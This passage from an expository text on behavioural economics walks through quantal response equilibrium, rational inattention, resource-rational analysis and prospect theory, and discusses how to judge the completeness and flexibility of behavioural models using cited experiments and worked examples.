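The column players came fairly close to the Nash prediction, but the row players followed their own payoff almost completely. The logit equilibrium predicts the direction of this effect but understates its size. With the same precision for both players, it can predict no more than about 85% of row players choosing top when X is 320, and no less than about 35% when X is 44. The equilibrium also assumes that players know how others choose, which people who play only once have no chance to learn.

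In repeated play, the logit model's predictions have been wrong in the other direction. The economist Jack Ochs had groups of 16 people play similar games for 56 to 64 rounds, with one of the row player's payoffs set at 1, 4 or 9 times the usual amount. Row players chose the better-paid option more often as its payoff rose, but the increase was smaller than the fitted logit equilibrium predicts. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey suggest in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002) that the players were risk averse, so a prize of 9 was worth less than nine times as much to them as a prize of 1.

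To check, they designed a game in which each player chooses between a safe option, which pays 160 or 200, and a risky one, which pays 10 or 370. If players care only about the average amount of money they win, the column player picks the risky option at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium, however noisy the choices are. In the experiment, column players picked it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. More noise would not have helped, because the model had the wrong objective. Adding risk aversion made the model fit the data, and the estimates of how risk-averse players were came out almost identical across three sets of games.

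### Shocks that can explain anything

The logit version makes definite predictions because it fixes the shape of the shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a modeller who is free to choose the shocks can match any behaviour in any finite game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the shocks must be independent and average zero, or if they may be related but must all have the same distribution.

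Suppose the motorway is 10 minutes slower on roadworks days, yet the commuter takes it on 90% of them. The modeller can fit this perfectly by giving the motorway a shock worth +11 minutes 90% of the time and −99 minutes the other 10%. The shock averages zero and makes the motorway seem better exactly 90% of the time. But it only restates the frequency that the modeller set out to explain. If the roadworks delay grew by 2 minutes and the shock stayed the same, the model would absurdly predict that the commuter never takes the motorway.

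Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote their 2005 paper partly in reply to an earlier version of this result. They accept it, and propose four conditions that any sensible noisy response should meet:

- Every option has some chance.
- A small change in payoffs does not make the probabilities jump.
- Raising an option's payoff, with the others unchanged, makes the agent choose it more often.
- The agent chooses better options more often than worse ones.

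The last condition excludes the rigged shock. They calculate that, in a game much like the one with X = 320, only 16.7% of all possible combinations of choice frequencies meet the conditions. For the 2001 experiment with X = 320, the conditions require the row player to choose top at least half the time and the column player to choose left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The observed frequencies, 96% for top and 16% for left, are within those limits.

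The limits still leave a lot of freedom. If each player has a separate precision, the logit model fits that result exactly, with λ at 0.28 for the row player and 0.045 for the column player. But this uses two adjustable numbers to match two observations, so the fit is no evidence for the model. Fitting the version with X = 44 in the same way is more informative. It gives 0.51 and 0.041, so the column player's precision hardly changes between the games, while the row player's nearly doubles. The row figures are rough, since they depend on payoff gaps of 11 cents and 5 cents, but carrying them over from one game to the other would still have tested the model.

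Haile and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which hold the shocks fixed while the payoffs or available actions change. They observe that researchers have usually estimated a new precision for each version of a game instead. Holding it fixed has had mixed results. One distribution of shocks explained how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma game, but Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games.

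A change in precision may also reflect an error in beliefs, since quantal response equilibrium assumes that players know how often the others choose each action. Friedman (2019) found that players' beliefs were biased in qualitatively different ways depending on their role, even though everyone had seen and played the same games. Friedman's explanation is that the player with the more asymmetric payoffs thinks more strategically. In the game with X = 320, that is the row player, who would then look more precise than the column player partly because their beliefs differ.

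### Harder problems make noisier choices

A fixed λ implies that only the gap in value makes a choice hard. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, show that this leaves out most of the difficulty in choosing between lotteries. They could not count mistakes in ordinary choices without knowing what each person wanted, so they used 2,220 problems with a correct answer and offered people a $10 bonus for naming the lottery with the highest average payout. On average, people got 27% of the problems wrong.

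Enke and Shubatt then looked for features that predicted the errors and combined them into an index of complexity. The most important feature measures how much the possible payouts of two lotteries differ beyond the difference in their averages. For example, an 80% chance of $20 is easy to compare with a 70% chance of $21 but harder to compare with a 21% chance of $70, although the last two lotteries have the same average payout of $14.70.

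They applied the index to about a million decisions in nearly 11,000 other problems, where people simply chose the lottery they wanted. The share of people who contradicted themselves when they faced the same problem five times was 35 percentage points higher for the most complex problems than for the least complex. The share who chose the lottery with the higher average payout was 39 points lower. Both effects were almost as strong when they compared problems with equally large gaps in average payout.

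A model in which people maximise the average payout with constant precision explains 46% of the variation in how often they choose each lottery. Letting precision fall with complexity adds one parameter and raises this to 60%. Prospect theory, which adds several parameters for how people distort payouts and probabilities, explains 58% with constant precision. Combining the two additions explains 69%. Prospect theory thus adds 12 points when precision is constant and 9 when it varies with complexity, so the two additions mostly explain different parts of the behaviour.

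### Noise that looks like a preference

Noise in an agent's judgement can average zero and still push its choices in a predictable direction if the ideal choice lies at or near the edge of what is possible. In the token game described earlier, a player who wants only tokens should put nothing into the pool. Suppose that player's judgement is off by 5 tokens, upwards half the time and downwards the other half. Nobody can contribute fewer than zero tokens, so the downward errors have no effect and the player contributes 2.5 tokens on average, which an observer could easily mistake for generosity.

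The probability of choosing an option also has edges, at 0% and 100%. Suppose someone who cares only about average payouts can choose between $8 for certain and a lottery that averages $10. With a precision of 1 per dollar, they take the lottery 88% of the time. If a more complicated lottery with the same average lowers their precision to 0.25, they take it 62% of the time, and seem to dislike risk or complexity. But if the lottery averages $8 and the certain payment is $10, the same loss of precision makes them take the lottery 38% of the time instead of 12%, and they seem to enjoy risk.

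Enke and Shubatt find this reversal in their data. They estimate a standard measure of attitude to risk, which equals 1 for someone who cares only about average payouts and is lower for someone who avoids risk. The estimate is 0.77 when the lottery pays more on average than the certain payment, and 1.04 when it pays less. Most laboratory experiments use only the first kind of problem, so Enke and Shubatt suspect that published estimates exaggerate people's dislike of small risks.

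The task with correct answers supports this reading, because attitudes to risk should not matter there. Overall, people named complex lotteries as the better option as often as simple ones. But they named complex lotteries less often than simple ones when the lottery was the right answer, and more often when it was the wrong one. Extra noise would produce this pattern, but a dislike of complexity would not.

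Extra noise of this sort moves a choice share towards 50% but not past it, so a modeller can distinguish the noise from a real preference. In the game with safe and risky options, column players chose the risky one only 35% of the time. Extra noise cannot explain this, because the share is 50% or more in every quantal response equilibrium without risk aversion.

Difficulty also matters in games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each model on a scale where random choice gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same data gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model with constant noise, risk aversion and one step of reasoning about the opponent scored 82%. Letting the noise vary from game to game, both in players' own choices and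 in what they expect of their opponents, raised the score to 96% with two steps of reasoning.

A second neural network set the noise for each game, which brings back some of the freedom that Haile and colleagues warned about. Zhu and colleagues limited this freedom in two ways. They scored the models on games left out of the training data, and they turned the noise estimates into an index that anyone can calculate from a game's payoffs. In 500 new games, people took longer to choose and felt less sure of their choices when the index was higher, although both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

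## Treating limited information and thinking as costs

Logit noise cannot produce the commuter's habit of taking the motorway through the roadworks. Another approach treats the effort of choosing well as a cost. The modeller subtracts this cost from the value of the choice and assumes that the agent maximises the difference. Some predictable errors then follow from the objective itself. For example, a commuter who wants short journeys may sensibly ignore some of the announcements because keeping track of them takes effort.

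### Putting a price on information

The best-known version is *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in macroeconomics. It measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. If the possible situations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their *entropy* is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all situations are equally likely. Suppose there are roadworks on 20% of days. A commuter who knows only this faces an entropy of 0.500. If a clue leaves the commuter 88% sure whether there are roadworks, whichever way it points, the entropy falls to 0.365. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in entropy, which here is 0.135.

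Sims's 2003 model gave the agent a fixed capacity for information. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay instead let the agent acquire as much information as it wants at a constant cost κ per unit, so it can pay more attention when more is at stake. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes this cost as the payoff the agent gives up for each unit of information. Matějka and McKay measure information by the reduction in entropy. They justify this by imagining an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, because the average number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to that reduction.

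The agent also chooses what to learn. It would be wasteful to distinguish between two clues that lead to the same action, so the information it buys is exactly the mutual information between the situation and its action. Let u(a, s) be the value of action *a* in situation *s*, P(a|s) the probability of taking that action in that situation, and P(a) its probability averaged over all situations. The agent chooses the probabilities P(a|s) to maximise

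average of u(a, s) − κ × average of ln[P(a|s) / P(a)]

where the second average is the mutual information. Shifting a little probability towards action *a* in situation *s* changes this total in proportion to u(a, s) − κ ln[P(a|s) / P(a)]. At the best solution, this quantity must be the same for every action the agent uses in that situation, or it could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Rearranging gives

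P(a|s) = P(a)e^(u(a, s)/κ) / [P(a)e^(u(a, s)/κ) + P(b)e^(u(b, s)/κ) + …]

This is the logit rule with precision 1/κ, except that each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it overall. If the agent has no reason to favour any action before learning, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to the plain logit rule.

### The commuter's habit as a solution

Suppose the right road now saves 8 minutes on either kind of day, and attention costs the commuter 4 minutes per unit of information. Since e^(8/4) is 7.39, the chances of taking the motorway are

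ordinary day: 7.39M / (7.39M + 1 − M)
roadworks day: M / (M + 7.39(1 − M))

where *M* is the motorway's overall share of trips. *M* must equal 80% of the first chance plus 20% of the second, which gives 0.89. (Always taking the motorway satisfies the same equation but leaves the commuter slightly worse off.)

| | Rational inattention, κ = 4 | Plain logit, λ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway on ordinary days | 98% | 88% |
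| Back road on roadworks days | 47% | 88% |
| Motorway on all days | 89% | 73% |
| Right road on all days | 88% | 88% |

The two commuters choose the right route equally often, but the inattentive one makes most of his mistakes on roadworks days. An observer who predicts that he will take the motorway on those days will be right 53% of the time. The model produces this habit without a psychological theory of how habits form.

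The gains are small. Compared with taking the motorway every day, this much attention saves 0.65 minutes a day, at a cost of 0.54. Never missing the roadworks would save 1.6 minutes, at a cost of 2. The plain logit pattern would save the same 0.65 minutes but require more information, raising the cost to 0.88.

The model also predicts how the commuter's behaviour would change with circumstances, which a fixed rule about habits does not. If the right road saved 16 minutes, the commuter would take the back road on 93% of roadworks days. If it saved less than about 5.5 minutes, or if roadworks occurred on fewer than 12% of days, the commuter would ignore road conditions and always take the motorway. If the council opened a road that the commuter knew was fastest every day, the commuter would always take it, because the agent in this model never chooses an option it knows to be worse in every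 situation.

Matějka and McKay also show that the model avoids the red-bus problem. An agent that knows in advance that two buses are equally good treats them as one option, so repainting some of the buses does not reduce the car's share.

### Testing whether people buy information sensibly

The modeller chose the commuter's κ, so the example does not show that anyone behaves this way. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed tests that do not require the analyst to know the cost of attention. The analyst records how often a person takes each action in each situation, then checks whether the person uses what they have learned well, so that no simple swap of actions would have given a better result, and whether they allocate their attention sensibly across problems.

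With two possible answers and a reward for the right one, the second check is easy to derive. Suppose someone is right with probability *A* when the reward is *r*, and with probability *B* when it is a larger amount *R*. Call the costs of the two levels of attention K(A) and K(B). If the person chose well both times, then

rA − K(A) ≥ rB − K(B)
RB − K(B) ≥ RA − K(A)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (R − r)(B − A) ≥ 0. So accuracy cannot fall when the reward rises, whatever the cost of attention.

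In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students 100 red and blue balls on a screen and paid them according to the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have been right every time by counting the balls, but very few did. In one experiment, 52 people had to judge whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red, and a correct answer earned them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Of the participants, 81% showed no significant violation of either check.

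Another experiment resembles the commuter's problem. The screen showed either 47 or 53 red balls, and 54 participants knew the chance of each before looking. They won $10 for a correct answer:

| Chance of 47 red balls | Wrong when there were 47 | Wrong when there were 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 29% |
| 60% | 12% | 38% |
| 75% | 10% | 40% |
| 85% | 9% | 51% |

As one number became more common, people made fewer mistakes when it appeared and more when the other did. The commuter's errors have the same pattern. This pattern does not prove that people were adjusting their attention, because someone who always saw the screen equally poorly, and sensibly leaned towards the likelier answer, would also produce it.

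Better evidence comes from an experiment in which an extra option made people more likely to choose one of the others. Each of the 28 participants faced two problems, in random order. In one, they chose between a certain 50 points and a gamble that depended on whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls. The gamble paid 30 or 40 points for 49 red balls and 52 or 55 for 51. Taking it could gain them at most 5 points, so studying the screen was hardly worth the effort. When there were 51 red balls, they took the gamble 28% of the time. The other problem added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made it worth studying the screen, and people who found 51 red balls then had good reason to take the gamble. With the third option available, they took the gamble 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls.

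Rational inattention can explain this result, but random utility models, including plain logit, cannot if the information people gather stays fixed. In that case, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

### Where the standard cost fails

The same experiments reject the particular cost that Matějka and McKay use. With two equally likely answers, their formula implies

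ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)] = reward / κ

so accuracy at one reward fixes κ and therefore accuracy at every other reward. If people are right 67% of the time for a 5% chance of the prize, κ is about 7, and they should almost never be wrong when the chance is 95%. In fact, they were wrong a quarter of the time. Pooling people with different costs could create a gap of this kind, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly too slowly 66 times and significantly too fast 8 times.

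The standard cost also does not account for how similar two situations are. In the last experiment, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls was above 50, and every correct answer paid the same. The formula depends only on payoffs, so it predicts that people will be as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. Psychologists have long found gradual curves like this in tests of perception, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) looks for information costs that can produce them.

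Dean and Neligh got a much better fit by changing the cost in two ways. They made neighbouring numbers of balls harder to distinguish than distant ones, and they replaced entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty, under which accuracy responds less to rewards. One set of these costs fit both experiments reasonably well. The published version of their paper (2023) reaches the same conclusion.

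The model therefore probably exaggerates how quickly the commuter's habit would weaken if the delays grew. It would also be unwise to rely on its prediction that the commuter ignores roadworks completely once they become rare enough. In the experiment with 47 and 53 balls, the standard cost predicts that some people will stop looking and always give the likelier answer, but only about 30% of those people did so.

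Evans and colleagues account for the distance between actions rather than between situations. A common alternative to mutual information, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, penalizes an agent for departing from its usual pattern of choices. But if a player in the token game has always contributed 20 tokens, the penalty is infinite for contributing either 19 or zero, because the player has never done either. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move, so the penalty can be 1 for switching to 19 tokens and 20 for switching to zero.

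The model's predictions depend on how the cost of changing a contribution grows with the distance moved. Each token a player keeps gains them 0.6 tokens, so moving *d* tokens towards zero gains 0.6d. If the cost is proportional to distance, the player should either move all the way to zero or stay put. If it is 0.1d², the player should move 3 tokens in each round, which resembles the gradual decline in the data. Neither version explains why players so often raised their contributions, so the model must still include noise or another motive.

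### Programs with limited computing power

A chess player can see the whole board, so the cost of finding a good move comes from computation rather than from gathering facts. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note that a program could be designed to find the right move and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore ask which program would perform best on a given machine in a given environment:

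best program = the program *l*, among all those machine *M* can run, with the highest average performance in environment *E*

They call an agent running this program *bounded-optimal*. It may choose bad moves, but no other program that fits on the machine would do better overall.

Such limits can change behaviour in ways that noise would not. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, unlimited reasoners betray each other from the start, because they work backwards from the last round. Russell and Subramanian recount Abraham Neyman's proof that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation for almost the whole game.

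Psychologists have applied a similar idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the problem a person is solving, list the available mental procedures and their costs, and work out which procedure best balances performance against cost. They then compare that procedure's predictions with people's behaviour and revise their assumptions about the procedures or costs.

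Resource-rational analysis can explain *anchoring*, a well-known bias, as a way to balance accuracy against effort. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. On this account, people start from the number in front of them and adjust it in small steps until another step is no longer worth the effort.

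Suppose a shopper judges what a used sofa is worth by starting from the asking price, which is typically £40 too high or too low. Each step of thought closes a fifth of the remaining gap and costs £2 worth of effort, and each £1 of error costs the shopper £1. After *n* steps the total cost is

40 × 0.8ⁿ + 2n

which is lowest when *n* is 7. If the sofa is worth £160 and the seller asks £200, the shopper ends up at about £168. The estimate is predictably too close to the asking price, because the shopper stops before the adjustment is complete. If errors cost twice as much, the shopper would take 10 steps and end up about £4 too high. The model therefore predicts that anchoring weakens when accuracy matters more and gets worse when people are short of time.

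### Deciding how much to think

To choose the best number of steps, the shopper must compare the benefits and costs of thinking. That comparison takes thought too, and so does deciding how carefully to make it. This regress strengthens Simon's complaint that people do not know their search costs. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best sequence of computations for a decision is often harder than making the decision.

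In a 1991 paper, the economist Barton Lipman gave conditions under which the regress converges, so that another level of deliberation no longer changes what the agent does. This makes the model logically consistent but does not make the calculation easier for a real person. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress in a more practical way, by optimising the program instead of each decision. The designer does the difficult calculation once, and the program then follows its rules without checking whether they are the best ones.

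People have no designer, though evolution and learning might fill that role. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) argues that this only moves the difficulty, and proves that no efficient method can solve every case of the general problem evolution would face. This gives good reason to doubt that human shortcuts are exactly optimal. But evolution does not have to solve every case, and a modeller who wants forecasts only needs people's shortcuts to be good enough in the situations they usually meet.

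Experiments can then test whether people come close. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) used a chess engine and a large set of online games to estimate how useful further thought was in each position. Players took longer when thinking was more useful, and they also took into account the disadvantage of using up their time.

People seem to be worse at judging what an aid to attention is worth. Suppose a tool raises someone's chance of completing a task correctly from 60% to 80%. If that person knows what attention costs them and already chooses their effort well, each extra dollar of reward should make the tool worth about 20 cents more to them. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make tasks easier. Participants offered more when the rewards were higher, but the increase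 was too small in every experiment, and experience and feedback did not reliably correct it. They may have been uncertain or mistaken about what attention cost them.

### Whether a cost can explain any behaviour

A sceptic can object that the modeller will always find some cost that makes the observed behaviour optimal, and for a single decision problem this is true. The modeller can assume that whatever the person learned had zero cost and that learning anything else had infinite cost. Similarly, if people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter has told them, the modeller can assume they misperceive the probabilities and then choose perfectly.

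The objection is much weaker when the same cost has to explain several problems. As the two inequalities showed, no fixed cost allows accuracy to fall when the reward rises. In Dean and Neligh's experiment with different rewards, 17% of participants significantly violated this condition, so the theory can fail even when the modeller is free to choose any cost. But the condition is weak and restricts only the response to rewards. The general theory does not limit how costs change when the probabilities change, so without a specific cost function it cannot predict what the commuter will do if roadworks become twice as common.

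A cost added to explain a failed prediction needs to be tested on new data. In an experiment described in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people could study a grid before making a guess, then saw another person's answer and could change their own. Someone who will switch whenever the two answers disagree always ends up with the other person's answer, so studying the grid first is wasted effort. Under a broad class of information costs, including the standard one, people who have studied the grid should therefore keep their guesses. Yet around 20% of those who had spent at least ten seconds on it switched when the other person disagreed. The paper points out that other costs could explain this, for example if people start looking, learn little and give up. That may be right, but it still needs such a test.

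More flexible models make the problem worse. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) includes separate costs for making decisions, for forming a picture of how the world works and for updating beliefs, and it allows the updating to be biased. Each parameter has a clear meaning, so the fitted model is easier to interpret. But with so many possible limits, a good fit to one set of choices is weak evidence of which limit caused them.

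Lieder and Griffiths replied to commentaries on their article by defending resource-rational analysis. They argue that it extends rational models to how people think, why thinking differs between people and changes over time, and how it could be improved. This defence is reasonable if the modeller uses the method to generate hypotheses and then tests them, but finding a cost that fits a bias is not enough to treat the bias as rational. The modeller should measure the cost separately or estimate it in one setting, then hold it fixed while predicting behaviour in another.

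Effort alone cannot explain some behaviour. In the 1950s, Leon Festinger and colleagues described cult members who became more committed after their predicted date for the end of the world passed. A cost of thinking could explain why they ignored the evidence, but not why it strengthened their belief. A modeller could assume that they valued the belief for its own sake, but that would change the objective.

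### Errors that a cheaper thinker can exploit

An agent can make the best use of its limited attention and still be predictable to someone for whom attention takes less effort. The motorway is the right road 88% of the times the inattentive commuter takes it, and a commuter who has solved the problem correctly knows this. An observer with the same clues cannot judge the road any better, but one who has checked the announcement can, and might win money by betting the commuter that the motorway will be slow. A sensible commuter would refuse such bets from anyone who might have checked.

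The observer could also make money by sending the commuter an alert. A perfectly reliable alert that took no effort to use would be worth about 1.5 minutes a day to the commuter, with 0.95 coming from faster journeys and 0.54 from attention saved. Competition to sell such alerts would make the error disappear, although the experiments by Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people might undervalue the alerts.

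The sofa seller benefits from the shopper's mistake and has no reason to correct it. If the seller asks £240 instead of £200 and the shopper still takes seven steps, the shopper's estimate rises from about £168 to £177. The seller only needs to know that people adjust too little.

But the shopper could remove this error with one multiplication, which takes much less effort than more steps of thought. Seven steps cover 79% of the distance from the asking price to the true value, so a shopper who knew this could extend the adjustment by 27% and reach it. The effort of thinking therefore explains the bias only if the shopper does not know how incomplete the adjustment is, or cannot apply the correction. Similarly, Bob always allows five minutes too few for his drive. He could fix the error once and never think about it again, so the daily effort of attention cannot explain why he keeps making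 it.

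## Comparing the model with accounts of psychological error

When the effort of thinking does not explain an error, a modeller can build the error into the model, for example by assuming that Bob underestimates every journey by five minutes. The most influential model of this kind is *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It describes how people choose between gambles, and researchers have since compared it with simpler models and with far more flexible ones.

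### What prospect theory predicts

In prospect theory people choose the gamble with the highest value, but they do not calculate value in the textbook way. They treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they replace each probability *p* with a weight w(p). If a gamble pays *z* with probability *p* and a smaller gain *y* otherwise, its value is

w(p)v(z) + [1 − w(p)]v(y)

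A common version uses these two functions:

v(z) = z^α for gains, and −(−z)^β for losses
w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

If γ and δ are both 1, w(p) equals p and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Lowering γ gives small probabilities more weight and large ones less, while lowering δ reduces all the weights.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimated these numbers from 8,906 answers by 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries, the students named the lowest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery. The estimates for gains were α = 1.024, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525.

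Consider a ticket with a 5% chance of £100 and a 95% chance of nothing. The weight on the £100 is

w(0.05) = 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.973) = 0.096

which is almost twice the true probability. Since α is close to 1, v hardly changes the result, and the ticket is worth about £10.20. Expected utility, fitted to the same answers, has an α of 0.98 and gives very different prices:

| Chance of winning £100 | Average payout | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
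|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £5 | £4.70 | £10.20 |
| 50% | £50 | £49.30 | £34.20 |
| 95% | £95 | £94.90 | £70.70 |

No other α would let expected utility match all three prices. Raising α to 1.31 would increase the first price to £10.20, but it would also increase the third to about £96.

Adding logit noise does not solve the problem either. Suppose someone can choose between the 5% ticket and a certain £7. If they care about the average payout and choose with noise, they take the £7 more than half the time, whatever their precision. Prospect theory with the same noise predicts that they usually take the ticket. Random errors in naming prices could raise the first price and lower the third, because nobody would name less than £0 or more than £100. But these errors would leave the middle price near £50, so they could not explain a price of £34.

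Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version also multiplies losses by a number, which they estimated at about 2.25. This predicts that most people would refuse an even chance of winning or losing £100. The number cannot be estimated from the Zurich data, because each lottery offered only gains or only losses, and a multiplier that applies to every outcome cancels out.

### Adding one error at a time

In 2013 the economist Matthew Rabin recommended building models like this as "portable extensions of existing models". The researcher adds a parameter for one error to a standard model. Some value of the parameter must give back the standard model, and the parameter must keep the same meaning in other settings. Prospect theory's weights meet the first condition, since expected utility is the case where γ and δ are 1. The weight in the food-trading example meets it too. The person there gave later days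 half the weight of the present day, and a weight of 1 would make that person consistent.

With this method, researchers can use data to estimate how large the error is, including whether it is zero. The rest of the model stays the same, so they can also see which predictions change because of the error. The method is portable, meaning that the same error is applied across settings, so researchers can't invent a new bias to fit each finding.

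This approach can model the commuter's habit. Suppose roadworks make the back road 8 minutes faster than the motorway, and the commuter overlooks a share θ of the announcements, choosing on those days as on any ordinary day. With a precision of 0.5 per minute and a θ of 0.7, the commuter takes the motorway on 52% of roadworks days, compared with 2% when θ is zero. Unlike a fixed rule about habits, the model still predicts that the commuter will use the 20-minute road almost every day if the council opens it.

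Rabin has applied the same idea to people's beliefs about chance. In a model Rabin developed with Dimitri Vayanos, someone who makes up a series of coin flips expects streaks to end. Counting each earlier head as +1 and each tail as −1, the chance that the next flip is a head is

0.5 − α × (last flip + δ × the one before + δ² × the one before that + …)

Here α and δ are unrelated to the α and δ in prospect theory. When α is zero, the model reduces to a fair coin. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the chance of a head after three heads in a row is 32.5%.

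### Making the comparison fair

A model with more parameters will usually fit the data better, even if the extra parameters only capture noise in the sample. Researchers therefore test models on data they did not use for fitting. Fudenberg and colleagues divided the students' answers at random into ten parts, estimated each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Comparing models with the same number of parameters also helps, but only roughly, because such models can still differ greatly in how much behaviour they could fit.

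The comparison also depends on how error is measured. Suppose 60% of commuters take the motorway. If a researcher counts wrong guesses, a model that predicts 100% scores better than one that correctly predicts 60%, because guessing "motorway" every time is wrong for 40% of commuters, while guessing it at random 60% of the time is wrong for 48%.

The usual statistical measure is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each person's actual choice. Given enough data, a candidate model that is exactly right will get the best score. But simple models of behaviour are hardly ever exactly right, and scores are hard to compare across data sets. If a model predicts that 70% of people will take the motorway and 70% do, its score is 0.61. If everyone takes the motorway, the score improves to 0.36, although the prediction is now wrong by 30 percentage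 points.

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, recommend adding up the squared differences between predicted and observed choice shares instead. In the motorway example this gives 0 for the perfect prediction and 0.18 for the other. d'Eon and colleagues accept that measures such as the log-likelihood are suitable for training a model, and object only to using them to judge how good it is.

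Finally, the test should match the forecast the modeller wants to make. When researchers split answers at random, the same lotteries appear in both the training and test data. This split tests how well a model predicts new answers to familiar questions. To test whether it can predict answers to new questions, researchers have to hold back whole lotteries, games or experiments.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a model captures

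Even the best possible model makes errors, because people give different answers to the same question. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a model's *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement over a simple baseline that it delivers:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

For the lotteries, the baseline predicts that people price each ticket at its average payout. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a table that lists the average answer to each lottery in the training data. The mean squared errors were:

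| Model | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of average answers | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's score is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or about 95%. Almost all of its remaining error comes from differences between people, so a better formula for the average person could reduce that error only slightly. To reduce it much further, the modeller would need to know something about each person, such as how they priced other lotteries.

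Whether expected utility's 11% matters depends on what is being forecast. When it predicts one person's answer, its typical error is about 10.0 (the square root of 99.67), while the lowest achievable error is 8.1. Differences between people don't affect the error in predicting the average answer. By the same arithmetic that separated bias from variance, expected utility misses the average price by about √(99.67 − 65.58), or 5.8, and prospect theory misses it by about 1.3. The simple model is therefore only somewhat worse for predicting one customer but much worse for predicting total sales.

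An error-based model can also be very incomplete. Fudenberg and colleagues collected 21,975 strings of eight made-up coin flips from people online, who were paid only if their strings could pass for random. The researchers tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, using the model by Rabin and Vayanos and an earlier one by Rabin. The better model was only 24% complete, so a belief that streaks will end explains part of the pattern in people's flips but leaves most of what an observer could predict unexplained.

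### Whether the theory could have fitted anything

A theory may score well because it describes people accurately or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. To distinguish these explanations, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, fitted models to invented data as well as real data. They took the 25 lotteries that offered gains and generated 100 random sets of prices. The prices had to lie between the two prizes, and a better lottery could not have a lower price than a worse one, but otherwise anything was possible. A model's *restrictiveness* is the average share of the baseline's error that remains when it is fitted to such data. Subtracting this from 100% gives its average completeness on invented data:

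| Model | Completeness on real data | Completeness on invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, all three parameters | 95% | 71% |
| Probability weights only (γ and δ) | 91% | 51% |
| Curved value and γ only | 84% | 57% |
| Expected utility (curved value only) | 18% | 19% |

Prospect theory's score of 95% is less impressive given that it would average 71% if people's prices were largely arbitrary. Dropping the curved value function lowers the score on the real data by only 4 points, and the simpler model rules out far more of the invented data. The version with γ and δ also does better than the other two-parameter version on both measures, although the two would look equally flexible if we only counted parameters.

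Expected utility fits the real prices no better than it fits the invented ones, so this comparison gives no evidence that it has captured a pattern in how people price gambles. It remains a useful baseline for judging what people ought to do, but adding two parameters for probability weights is clearly worthwhile for predicting their prices.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter score that lowers a theory's completeness if many of the parameter values the theory allows would predict badly. This penalty matters most to a modeller who has no data from the new setting and so cannot tell which values to use.

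### Noise does better in games

In games, a model with an objective and noise can beat a well-known account of limited reasoning. The *cognitive hierarchy model* assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compared it with a simpler model in which everyone treats the opponent as random and then follows the logit rule. Both models have one free parameter. The data were 21,393 choices by people playing 466 games for the first time:

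| Model | Completeness on real data | Completeness on invented data |
|---|---|---|
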